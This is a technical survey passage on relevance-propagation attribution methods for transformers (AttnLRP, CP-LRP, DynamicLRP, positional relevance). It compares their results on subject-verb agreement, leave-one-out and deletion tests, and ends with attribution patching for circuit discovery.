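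AttnLRP also scores internal units. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which Phi-1.5 completes with "Arctic", one of the most relevant MLP neurons was number 3948 in layer 17. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most were about cold. Achtibat and colleagues switched this neuron off and strongly amplified a neuron they had found by explaining the word "sweets" in a different prompt. The model then placed ice bears in "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This shows that the chosen neurons influence the output, but CP-LRP can score MLP neurons too, and a few selected examples do not show which method finds better ones.

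### AttnLRP as a modified gradient

The original AttnLRP library, LXT, replaces the backward pass of every layer. Arras and colleagues showed that changing a few layers in the forward pass is enough. The softmax needs no change at all. If the relevance of each weight equals the weight times its derivative, written $s_j\,ds_j$, the ordinary chain rule gives each matching score the derivative

$$dx_i=\sum_j s_j(\delta_{ij}-s_i)\,ds_j=R'_i-s_i\sum_j R'_j$$

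and multiplying by $x_i$ gives the AttnLRP rule. For a product $z=ab$, they halve the gradient by detaching half of the result, as in the gated MLPs. The score of $a$ is then $\tfrac12ab\,dz$, half the relevance of the product, as the uniform rule requires. The code below does this for the head in the second row of the table of heads:

```python
import torch

def halve(z):                              # same value, half the gradient
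    return 0.5 * z + (0.5 * z).detach()

q = torch.tensor(1., requires_grad=True)
k = torch.tensor([2., 0.], requires_grad=True)
v = torch.tensor([1., 4.], requires_grad=True)

weights = torch.softmax(halve(q * k), dim=0)
out = halve(weights * v).sum()             # 1.36
dq, dk, dv = torch.autograd.grad(out, (q, k, v))

q * dq     # -0.16
k * dk     # -0.16, 0
v * dv     #  0.44, 0.24
```

AttnLRP on a language model is therefore gradient-times-input with three changes. It halves the gradient of every product of activations, holds the normalization scale constant, and replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. The normalization and activation changes restore conservation exactly. Halving the gradient restores it for products, but the unmodified softmax then partly breaks it again.

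Arras and colleagues timed their version against LXT on the first 1,000 sentences of their dataset. On two types of GPU, the median speed-up factor was 1.83 to 1.98 for BERT-base and 1.54 to 1.61 for Llama-3.2-1B. Both versions need a constant number of passes, whereas AtMan and similar methods need one run of the model per token.

The gradient form is also used outside text. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies it to forecasting transformers to estimate how much each input variable matters. It averages the absolute scores over many samples and uses the result as a proxy for the expected squared derivative. Only the ranking matters for this use, since absolute values do not sum to the output.

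### Relevance for positions

Attention ignores word order, so transformers need a separate signal for position. BERT and GPT-2 add a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma use a rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key vector by an angle that grows with its position, so the matching score depends on the distance between two tokens. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), including Chefer and Wolf, argue in *Revisiting LRP* that LRP methods lose relevance by ignoring these encodings.

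For an added position vector the argument is straightforward. The network's first layer reads the sum $z_i=E_i+P_i$ of the word's embedding and the position vector, and the epsilon rule divides the relevance between them:

$$R(P_i)=P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{P_i+E_i+\varepsilon}$$

Suppose one embedding entry has a relevance of 2 and is the sum of 3 from the word and −1 from the position. The word then receives a relevance of 3 and the position −1. A method that reports only the word's share gives a total of 3 instead of 2, which violates conservation. Reporting the relevance of the sum easily avoids this, but it does not separate the word's contribution from the position's.

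Rotary encoding is different. The rotation at a given position is a fixed linear map, and AttnLRP can pass all the relevance of a rotated query back to the query before rotation. Nothing goes missing. Bakish and colleagues instead treat the rotation matrix as a factor in its own right and apply the uniform rule, so that position $i$ receives in each layer

$$R(\mathrm{Rot}_i)=\tfrac12R(\tilde Q_i)+\tfrac12R(\tilde K_i)$$

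where $\tilde Q_i$ and $\tilde K_i$ are the rotated query and key. Their proof that this conserves relevance therefore doesn't separate it from AttnLRP's treatment of the rotation. What changes is who gets the relevance. A token's position takes half of what its query and key receive, even when the rotation angle is zero and the matrix has no effect. The positional score measures how much relevance passed through the token's matching scores, and not how much the position itself mattered.

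The last step does not preserve the total relevance. For each token, the method adds the positive relevance of its embedding to the positive positional relevance from every layer and drops the negative values.

Bakish and colleagues ran the restoring and pruning tests on LLaMA 2-7b, fine-tuned to rate film reviews, and on LLaMA 3-8b, which answered multiple-choice questions without fine-tuning. A larger area or a smaller squared error means a better result.

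| Model and method | Restoring, area | Restoring, error | Pruning, area | Pruning, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.63 | 0.777 | 6.55 |
| LLaMA 2, position only | 0.771 | 6.79 | 0.771 | 6.82 |
| LLaMA 2, combined | 0.796 | 6.52 | 0.790 | 6.33 |
| LLaMA 3, AttnLRP | 0.365 | 66.4 | 0.354 | 68.9 |
| LLaMA 3, position only | 0.374 | 61.0 | 0.364 | 63.1 |
| LLaMA 3, combined | 0.377 | 61.3 | 0.368 | 63.4 |

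The combined method beats AttnLRP in all eight comparisons, but by modest amounts. On next-word prediction with LLaMA 3, the gains were even smaller, about 0.5% in area and 3% in error. The claim of better results on every measure has one exception, the pruning error on Tiny-LLaMA, which was lower with AttnLRP (4.03 against 4.08). The text reports a 51% improvement in that model's restoring error, but this figure is for the position-only scores, and the combined method improved it by 39%.

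The position-only scores come close to AttnLRP or beat it, even though they ignore the relevance of the word embeddings. Bakish and colleagues take this as evidence that position carries a large part of the signal. But because of how the rule works, the result may instead show that the relevance passing through queries and keys is a good guide to which tokens matter.

Their ablation suggests that the gain over AttnLRP depends on adding up the positive relevance separately for each layer, a step that breaks conservation. Without this step, the restoring area on LLaMA 2 fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. The step prevents negative relevance in late layers from cancelling positive relevance in earlier ones. The ablation did not apply it to AttnLRP itself.

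On images, the results were mixed. With DeiT, a family of vision transformers, the combined method kept the predicted class more stable as the least relevant patches were removed, by an average of 3.97 points over three model sizes. When the most relevant patches were removed first, it did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons, by at most 1.2 points. It separated objects from the background slightly better in all three sizes, raising the overlap with the annotated object from 50.1% to 51.4% in the largest model and from 52.9% to 55.9% in the smallest.

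### Rules for elementary operations

Every rule so far applies to a type of layer, and software such as LXT needs a modified copy of each model it supports. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead defines rules for elementary array operations, such as addition, multiplication and reshaping. New architectures mostly recombine the same operations, so a fixed set of rules can cover them. The paper's system, DynamicLRP, has rules for 47 operations.

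It works on the graph that PyTorch records during the forward pass to compute gradients. Each node of the graph stands for one operation and stores only what its derivative needs, which is sometimes too little for LRP. For example, the derivative of $a+b$ with respect to either term is 1, so an addition node stores neither term. A proportional rule needs both to divide the relevance.

When the two terms of an addition were not stored, DynamicLRP uses a placeholder that Lee and Millan Arias call a promise. The program records the relevance at the addition and continues towards the input until it reaches nodes that did store their values. From those it recomputes the two terms, divides the relevance between them, and applies the rules it had skipped along the way. Residual connections can make two parts of the graph wait for each other, in which case the program searches ahead out of order.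 The total work stays within a constant factor of an ordinary backward pass.

The rule that Lee and Millan Arias suggest for additions divides relevance by absolute size:

$$R_a=\frac{|a|}{|a|+|b|}\,R_{a+b}$$

This avoids the explosion of relevance that Chefer and colleagues found in residual connections. When a stream value of 100 is added to a block output of −99, they receive 0.503 and 0.497 of the relevance instead of 100 and −99 times it. But the rule ignores sign, so a block that pushed against the result gets relevance of the same sign as the stream it opposed. Bach and colleagues had warned about this type of rule in 2015. The rule also breaks the link with modified gradients, since the gradient of a sum does not depend on the size of its terms.

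Lee and Millan Arias counted the nodes in the computation graphs of 15 text, image and audio models, including the state-space model Mamba. DynamicLRP had a rule for all but 25 of the 31,465 nodes. The exceptions were one weight-normalization node and 24 copies of a splitting operation in Mamba. This count measures how many models the software can run on, but doesn't test whether its scores are right.

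On SQuAD v2, the highest-scoring token lay inside the annotated answer for 93.7% of questions with RoBERTa-large and 95.1% with Flan-T5-large. Lee and Millan Arias compared these figures with AttnLRP's 94%, which was measured on the larger Flan-T5-XL. They used the AttnLRP rules only for Flan-T5, so RoBERTa reached a similar figure without those rules.

On ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both had an area of 1.46 between their deletion curves, while gradient-times-input had −0.003, no better than random scores. DynamicLRP ran about 1.6 times as fast as AttnLRP but used more memory (1.6 gigabytes against 0.96). In this test, DynamicLRP sent relevance only through the last product of each attention block and skipped the softmax. That is closer to CP-LRP than to AttnLRP, so the tie is not evidence for or against the softmax rule. The tie is consistent with the ViT results of Achtibat and colleagues,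 where CP-LRP with the gamma rule came close to AttnLRP.

On VGG-16, a convolutional network without attention, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, compared with 1.69 for Zennit, an established LRP library, and 1.50 for SmoothGrad. Lee and Millan Arias state that each operation conserves relevance, but for Flan-T5 they use AttnLRP's softmax rule, which returns 0.43 of a unit of relevance in the three-token example.

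## 2025: tests against annotated evidence and against leave-one-out

By 2025, most of the evidence for each propagation rule came from the team that had proposed it. Two studies that year compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP on new tests. Arras et al. tested whether the scores identify the word that grammatically determines a prediction, and AttnLRP beat CP-LRP on four of six models. You et al., who had no part in developing LRP, tested whether the scores agree with leave-one-out, and CP-LRP agreed more closely.

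### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues took almost 30,000 Wikipedia sentences from an existing dataset, each with one to four misleading nouns between subject and verb. In "The keys to the cabinet are", for example, the verb agrees with "keys", but the closer noun "cabinet" suggests "is". An automatic parser marked the subject of each sentence. They dropped unsuitable sentences, such as those where the parser found no clear subject, which left about 28,800.

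They explain a difference between two logits instead of a single logit:

$$f=\mathrm{logit}(\text{predicted verb form})-\mathrm{logit}(\text{other verb form})$$

The scores therefore concern only the choice between singular and plural. LRP needs no new rule for this, because the difference is a linear function of the model's final vector.

The six models predict the correct verb form in 92% to 97% of cases, and the evaluation includes only those cases. BERT receives the whole sentence with the verb hidden, about 30 tokens on average. GPT-2 and Llama receive only the text before the verb, about 11 tokens, so random scoring picks out the subject more often for these models. The table gives top-2 accuracy, how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belongs to the subject.

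| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT2-small | GPT2-XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
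| ALTI-Logit | | | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |

Gradient-times-input performs at chance on GPT2-small and only modestly above chance on Llama. Both LRP variants beat it by a wide margin on every model, which is the clearest support for the propagation rules in the tests against annotated evidence.

These results are weaker evidence for conservation itself. Gradient size, the sum of the absolute or squared derivatives for each token, has no sign and conserves nothing, but it tied with AttnLRP on BERT-base and found the subject more than twice as often as gradient-times-input on GPT2-small. Multiplying the gradient by the input therefore gave worse results on these models, probably because large positive and negative products cancel within a token's vector. On Llama, the accuracy of gradient size dropped almost to chance, so only the decomposition methods did well on all the models they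 covered.

AttnLRP is better than CP-LRP on BERT and Llama, but worse on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues write that they cannot yet explain why the ranking differs between model families. On Llama, part of AttnLRP's advantage may come from the gated MLP, where Achtibat and colleagues had found a large gain from giving the gate's input a share of the relevance. The gated MLP cannot explain why the ranking differs between BERT and GPT-2, because both use plain GELU layers.

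Two of the three other measures reported with top-2 accuracy are the mean reciprocal rank and the share of all positive relevance that falls on the subject. The mean reciprocal rank averages a score that is 1 if the subject ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on, and it mostly agrees with top-2 accuracy. On Llama-3.2-1B, the subject's share of positive relevance is 39% for AttnLRP, 22% for CP-LRP, 18% for gradient-times-input and 13% for random scores, so even the best method puts most of its positive relevance on other words.

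The last measure counts a token as correct if it has positive relevance inside the subject, or zero or negative relevance outside it. Gradient-times-input scored highest, but its scores were mostly close to the 0.50 that random relevance scores give, and every other method scored below 0.50. Arras and colleagues conclude that the sign of the relevance does not separate the subject from the rest of the sentence. This is unsurprising for methods that spread a positive total over a whole sentence.

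The study comes from LRP's developers, including Wojciech Samek, who also co-wrote the AttnLRP paper and the 2015 paper that introduced LRP. In the GPT-2 columns, however, a competing method does better than their newest one, which makes the comparison more credible.

### ALTI-Logit and the MLP

The competitor is ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. It uses the fact that the last vector in the residual stream is a sum. Apart from biases, the logit of a word $w$ is

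$$\mathrm{logit}_w=\sum_l o^{l}U_w+\sum_l\sum_j T^{l}_{j}(x^{l-1}_j)\,U_w+x^0U_w$$

Here $U_w$ is the column of the unembedding matrix for $w$, $o^l$ is the output of the MLP in layer $l$ at the final position, and $x^0$ is the embedding there. $T^l_j(x_j^{l-1})$ is the part of the attention block's output that comes from position $j$. It is linear in $x_j^{l-1}$ because ALTI-Logit holds the attention weights and the normalization scale constant, as CP-LRP does.

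Each attention term says how many logits a position added, but by the middle layers a position's vector already contains information from other tokens. ALTI-Logit therefore estimates what proportion of each vector comes from each input token. It writes each layer's vectors as weighted averages of the previous layer's vectors, with weights that sum to one, and multiplies these weights across layers. In an example from the paper, two positions add 10 and 4 logits to the next word "time". The token "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so it receives

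$$10\cdot\tfrac12+4\cdot\tfrac14=6$$

ALTI-Logit keeps the MLP outputs at the final position as separate terms in the sum and assigns them to no token. It includes MLPs at earlier positions because their outputs are part of the vectors $x_j$ that attention takes as input. It distributes their contribution among tokens in the proportions estimated from attention, without analyzing the computation inside the MLP.

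These unassigned terms matter for the quantity in the benchmark, since Ferrando and colleagues found single MLP neurons that push the prediction towards singular verbs when the subject is singular. ALTI-Logit still had the highest top-2 accuracy on both GPT-2 models, probably because attention has already added information about the subject's number to the vector that the last MLPs take as input. If a complete method would divide the MLPs' contribution among the tokens in roughly the same proportions as the attention terms, leaving it out changes the total but not the ranking.

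ALTI-Logit can therefore find the subject in GPT-2 without a rule for the GELU and without assigning the whole logit to tokens. This does not show that propagating relevance through the MLPs makes attributions worse, because ALTI-Logit also replaces LRP's signed shares with proportions, which avoids large cancelling scores. Arras and colleagues did not compare one LRP variant with and without propagation through the MLPs, which would have settled the point.

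ALTI-Logit ties with CP-LRP on the smaller Llama model and falls well behind it on the larger one. Arras and colleagues had to extend ALTI-Logit to Llama themselves, and in their heatmaps it gives high scores to the beginning-of-text token as well as to the subject. It is unclear whether the missing MLP rule or this token causes the drop.

Their benchmark also corrects an error in the earlier one, where Ferrando and colleagues had marked the first subject in each sentence as the evidence, even when the verb belonged to another clause. Correcting the labels raised the mean reciprocal rank of ALTI-Logit on GPT2-small from about 0.60 to 0.81, an increase larger than the gap between most of the methods.

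### A product of three numbers

You and colleagues begin with $x_1x_2x_3$ at 2, 3 and 4, which equals 24. A program can compute it as $(x_1x_2)x_3$ or as $x_1(x_2x_3)$. In the first version, the uniform rule gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1x_2$, which passes 6 to each of its factors. In the other version, $x_1$ gets the 12. The table adds three more ways to score the same product:

| Method | $x_1=2$ | $x_2=3$ | $x_3=4$ | Total |
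|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rule, $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Uniform rule, $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Uniform rule, one three-way product | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Gradient-times-input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Setting any factor to zero makes the whole product zero, so the leave-one-out scores sum to 72. No method that conserves relevance can match them. Gradient-times-input matches them exactly, and it does so for both bracketings because the gradient depends only on the function.

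Although leave-one-out totals are too large when features need each other, they are too small when features can replace each other. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, discuss a model that outputs 1 if either of two features is present. When both are present, leave-one-out gives each a score of 0, as it did for the two negative words in a film review, while a conserving method's scores must sum to 1.

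You et al. therefore compare the pattern of the scores rather than their totals. They measure the Pearson correlation with leave-one-out, which is 1 when two sets of scores are proportional and about 0 when they are unrelated. By this measure, the three-way split (8, 8, 8) has the right proportions, and the bracketing makes the uneven splits wrong.

The bracketing affects how relevance is divided in attention because a head multiplies queries, keys and values. With the usual order, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to the value before any reaches the softmax, and the query and key share the rest. Some models use linear attention, which drops the softmax, so they can multiply keys by values first. This takes less computation for long texts, and the query would then receive half of the relevance.

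To test this on data, You and colleagues trained a small linear-attention network on handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. They ran it with both orders of multiplication, using the same weights. Both versions compute the same function, which classified about 85% of the digits correctly.

AttnLRP's scores for the two versions correlated at 0.79 instead of 1. Their correlation with leave-one-out was 0.07 for one version and −0.07 for the other. Integrated gradients conserves the change in output and, as it must, gave identical scores for both versions. Those scores correlated with leave-one-out at −0.37, so neither property was enough to make the method agree with leave-one-out. The experiment did not include CP-LRP or gradient-times-input.

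### Leave-one-out in BERT

The second experiment used BERT-base models fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews from SST (short sentences) and IMDB (long reviews). For leave-one-out, You and colleagues blocked attention to one token at a time and recorded the change in the logit. They also ran deletion tests and measured the gap between the two curves. On IMDB, they deleted tokens in blocks of 16 to save time.

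| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, deletion gap | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP, while on IMDB the two agree with it about equally well. In You et al.'s deletion tests, CP-LRP trails AttnLRP by 0.04 on SST but is ahead on IMDB, so their statement that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP in these tests holds only on SST.

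The bottom row shows that the two tests have little in common. Leave-one-out scores give a mediocre ranking for the deletion test, and on IMDB both LRP variants do about twice as well. Long reviews repeat their verdict many times, which probably makes the leave-one-out scores small and noisy. A low correlation with such scores is weak evidence against a method.

CP-LRP's better agreement on SST is surprising because blocking a token redirects attention to the others, an effect CP-LRP ignores by design. In the small head from the earlier sections, ignoring it made CP-LRP rank the two tokens in the wrong order. Either such cases matter little in these BERT models, or AttnLRP's linear approximation of the softmax captures them so poorly that including it lowers the agreement.

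You and colleagues also switched from AttnLRP's treatment of attention to CP-LRP's in only some of the 12 layers:

| Layers with CP-LRP's treatment | SST, correlation | SST, deletion gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 2 to 12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
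| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, nearly all the gain in agreement comes from the upper half of the network. Changing layer 10 alone raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32, the largest gain from any single layer. On IMDB, however, changing only the last two layers lowered the correlation to 0.20. The conclusion that AttnLRP goes wrong in the middle and late layers is therefore based mainly on SST.

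The deletion gaps on SST are also unstable. Changing all 12 layers instead of only layers 2 to 12 lowers the gap from 0.98 to 0.79, but changing layer 1 alone raises it from 0.83 to 0.87. The effect of layer 1 therefore changes sign depending on the other layers, and the drop of 0.19 is almost five times the 0.04 difference between AttnLRP and CP-LRP, which makes that difference meaningless.

You et al. attribute the poor agreement to the softmax rule. But switching to CP-LRP both stops relevance from passing through the softmax and gives the values all of the relevance instead of half. They acknowledge that the gap reflects both changes. A version that sends half to the values and discards the rest would separate the two effects. As a possible remedy, they propose a single rule for larger parts of the attention block but leave it for future work.

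The study's text experiments cover only BERT and omit gradient-times-input. The results therefore help in choosing between two ways of handling attention, but they don't show whether either one beats gradient-times-input on leave-one-out. Because BERT has no gated MLP, the results also don't test the gains that Achtibat and colleagues measured for gated MLPs on LLaMA 2.

### Why the tests disagree

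On BERT-base alone, AttnLRP finds the grammatical subject more often, CP-LRP agrees better with leave-one-out on short reviews, and the deletion test barely distinguishes them. Differences between the tasks may explain part of this. Subject-verb agreement depends on finding the right noun among several, so where a head attends may matter more there than in judging a review. The tests also measure different things.

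**The order of removal** can decide the winner. Suppose a review gets a negative score of 1, of which "dreadful" or "awful" supplies 0.6, either word being enough, and "boring" supplies 0.4. The table gives the average drop in the score over three deletions for different rankings:

| Ranking, most relevant first | Deleting the most relevant first (higher is better) | Deleting the least relevant first (lower is better) | Gap |
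|---|---|---|---|
| boring, dreadful, awful | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| dreadful, boring, awful | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| dreadful, awful, boring | 0.53 | 0.60 | −0.07 |

Ranking "boring" in the middle gives the best possible result when the least relevant words are removed first and the worst possible result when the most relevant are removed first. The two tests also disagree on SST. When the most relevant tokens are removed first, AttnLRP lowers the output further (0.05 against 0.22 for CP-LRP). When the least relevant are removed first, CP-LRP keeps it higher (1.00 against 0.88). The gap between the curves combines both results, so it doesn't show that each method does better on a different test.

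Studies differ in how they remove a token. Achtibat and colleagues set its embedding to zero, and You and colleagues block attention to it. Edin and colleagues replace it with a mask token, or with the end-of-text token in GPT-2, which has no mask token. In the small head with matching scores of 2 and 0 and values of 1 and 4, blocking the first token raised the output from 1.36 to 4. Setting that token's embedding to zero makes its matching score and value 0, so it still receives half the attention and the output is 2. The token's effect, measured as the original output minus the new one, is therefore −2.64 with blocking and −0.64 with a zero embedding.

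Image research has the same problem on a larger scale. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) notes that replacements range from a simple average colour to realistic in-painting. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compares attribution methods with random noise and traces part of the drop in the classifier's output to the unnatural, isolated pixels that deletion leaves. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* starts from the finding that different evaluation strategies rank the methods in conflicting orders.

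**The possible range of scores** differs between models. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with two linear models of four features, all equal to 1:

$$f_1=0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4,\qquad f_2=0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4$$

For a linear model, the exact contributions are known. Deleting features in the correct order gives an average drop of 0.75 for $f_1$ and 0.90 for $f_2$. Both explanations are perfect, but $f_2$ scores higher because it depends mostly on one feature. In trained models, the highest drop any ranking could achieve on the same short reviews averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. A score of 0.25 is therefore nearly perfect for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

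Their remedy is to search for the best and worst possible orderings and rescale the score between them:

$$\text{normalized score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible}-\text{lowest possible}}$$

Trying every ordering of $N$ tokens takes $N!$ evaluations, so for longer texts the search keeps only the most promising orderings at each step. Even then, a 512-token text took about 10 minutes on one GPU.

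Normalization often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the ranking of methods within a model. Agreement between the rankings before and after normalization, where 1 means no change, was between 0.81 and 0.99 for methods and as low as 0.25 for models. Comparisons of LRP rules on one model therefore probably hold after normalization, although Edin and colleagues tested eight other attribution methods, not LRP. However, AttnLRP's scores of 2.50 on LLaMA 2 and 0.83 on BERT don't show which model it works better on.

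Five of those eight methods also need a reference input, and Edin and colleagues gave them the mask token that the deletion test inserts. This should favour them over gradient-times-input, which implicitly uses zero as its reference. Edin and colleagues also mention the objection that perturbation tests are themselves attribution methods, so a good result may show only that two methods resemble each other. This objection applies most directly to a correlation with leave-one-out.

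Testing against annotations assumes that the model uses the evidence a linguist would use. In "Many people have", the word "many" already shows that the subject is plural, so a model can choose the verb without looking at "people". Ferrando and colleagues left out two sets of test sentences for this reason. Arras and colleagues kept only sentences with misleading nouns, which makes it harder to choose the verb without the subject, but these sentences can still have a quantifier before the subject. BERT also reads the words after the verb, where a later "their" can show that the subject is plural. An accurate method would assign relevance to such words and score lower as a result.

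Ferrando and colleagues found that their decompositions matched the annotated evidence better than input erasure, a form of leave-one-out, did. This result counts against either leave-one-out or the annotations, depending on which one we treat as the standard, so neither can serve as an undisputed ground truth for the other.

### Impossibility theorems

Some of the difficulty is mathematical. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. It proves that, for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, any such method can fail to improve on random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. The inference tasks include describing how the model behaves near an input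 and identifying features that it should not rely on. The proof shows that failure is possible, not that these methods always fail.

Completeness is another name for conservation. Linearity usually means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models equal the same weighted sum of their separate scores. LRP meets these conditions only in part. CP-LRP conserves relevance apart from biases, and AttnLRP also loses some in the softmax. LRP is linear in the sense that if two networks run side by side and a last layer adds their outputs, the proportional rule adds their scores.

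As a method for explaining functions, however, LRP is not linear. Subtracting $x_1(x_2x_3)$ from $(x_1x_2)x_3$ gives a function that is zero for every input, so a linear method must give every input a score of zero. The uniform rule instead gives (6, 6, 12) − (12, 6, 6) = (−6, 0, 6). Under this definition, the theorem does not automatically cover LRP, but only because LRP's scores depend on how the function is implemented, which is not a point in its favor.

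Conservation alone can produce a milder version of the problem. The functions $f(x)=x$ and $g(x)=3x-2x^2$ both equal 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$. Because there is only one input, any conserving method must give it a score of 1 for both functions at $x=1$. Yet a small increase in $x$ from there raises $f$ and lowers $g$. Gradient-times-input gives 1 and −1, which have the right signs. Setting $x$ to zero lowers both outputs by 1, so the conserving score here measures the effect of removing the input, not the effect of changing it slightly.

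*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. The proof needs only the Rashomon property, which holds when equally accurate models can rely on different features. The paper works through decision-tree ensembles and a form of linear regression. The theorem concerns several models, whereas LRP explains one fixed network, so it gives no reason to prefer one LRP rule over another. It is a reason not to treat one model's scores as facts about the data, since another model might choose verbs equally well by reading other words.

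Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then answering it by running the model repeatedly, which they show can outperform more complex attribution methods. For subject-verb agreement, this would mean changing only "keys" to "key" and checking whether the model switches from "are" to "is". The changed sentence is ordinary English, so the test avoids the unnatural inputs that deletion creates, but someone has to suspect the right word beforehand.

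## 2025 to 2026: conservation rules in the search for circuits

The tests so far evaluated the scores of input tokens, but the backward pass also scores every unit inside the network. Researchers use these internal scores to find circuits, which are small sets of components (attention heads, MLPs or single neurons) that together produce a particular behaviour. Internal scores are easier to check in one respect, because an experimenter can replace an activation with one the model produced on another real text, which is less artificial than deleting words.

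### Activation patching and attribution patching

The experiment needs two prompts that differ in a controlled way. A common pair comes from the Indirect Object Identification (IOI) task. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary", and exchanging the two roles gives a prompt that should continue with "John". The experimenter runs the model on both prompts, then runs it on the first prompt again with one component's activation replaced by its value from the second. The effect of the component is the change in a metric $L$, usually the difference between the logits of the two names:

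$$c(n)=L\big(x\mid n\leftarrow n(x')\big)-L(x)$$

Here $n(x)$ is the activation of component $n$ on the prompt $x$, and $x'$ is the other prompt. This procedure, activation patching, takes one run per component. *AtP* (2024) points out that a state-of-the-art model may have billions of components.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

$$\hat c(n)=\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)^\top\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n(x)}$$

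Attribution patching is gradient-times-input with the difference in activation between the two prompts in place of the input. It is exact if the rest of the network is linear, and otherwise its accuracy varies. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the method's estimates with the true effects of connections between components and found a weak fit ($R^2=0.27$), with the estimates about twice as large. For one outlying connection, the metric followed a concave curve as the activation moved towards its value on the other prompt, so the slope at the start overstated the effect.

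### Why the gradient is wrong for MLP outputs

An MLP's output is computed after its GELU, so replacing the output bypasses the GELU. The errors come from later layers, especially from normalization and the GELUs of later MLPs.

Suppose the residual stream holds (7, 1), of which an MLP wrote (6, 0). The next normalization, simplified here, divides by the length of the vector, and the metric is the first entry minus the second. It equals $6/7.07=0.85$. The table gives the effect of replacing the MLP's output with its value from another prompt:

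| MLP output on the other prompt | True effect | Gradient | Gradient with the length held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 6) | −1.70 | −1.09 | −1.70 |
| (3, 0) | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.42 |

In the first row, the two entries of the stream swap places and the vector keeps its length, so holding the length constant gives the exact effect. The gradient underestimates this effect by a third, because a small step in this direction would shorten the vector, while the full step does not. In the second row, the MLP's output shrinks by half. This shortens the vector, and normalization scales it back up, which offsets most of the reduction. Holding the length constant leaves out this compensation and overstates the effect by a factor of 3.5.

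The two IOI prompts contain the same names in different roles, so their activations probably have similar lengths, as in the first row. Similar lengths would favour a constant scale in this task.

A GELU in a later MLP adds its own error. If a patch moves the neuron's input from $z$ to $z'$, attribution patching multiplies the change by the tangent slope at $z$, while the identity rule multiplies it by $\Phi(z)$, the ratio of output to input:

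| Change of input | True change in output | Tangent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to −1 | −1.00 | −2.17 | −1.68 |
| −1 to 1 | 1.00 | −0.17 | 0.32 |
| 1 to 0 | −0.84 | −1.08 | −0.84 |
| 2 to 1 | −1.11 | −1.09 | −0.98 |

The tangent has the wrong sign in the second row. The ratio is exact only when the patch takes the input to zero, and the tangent is more accurate for the modest change in the last row. DeepLIFT's Rescale multiplier, with the other prompt as the reference, is the slope that always fits a single neuron. Attribution patching already runs the model on that prompt, so the multiplier would need little extra computation.

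A slower remedy keeps the true derivative but averages it over $T$ points between the two activations, in the manner of integrated gradients:

$$\hat c_{\mathrm{IG}}(n)=\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)^\top\,\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n(x)+\frac{i-0.5}{T}(n(x')-n(x))}$$

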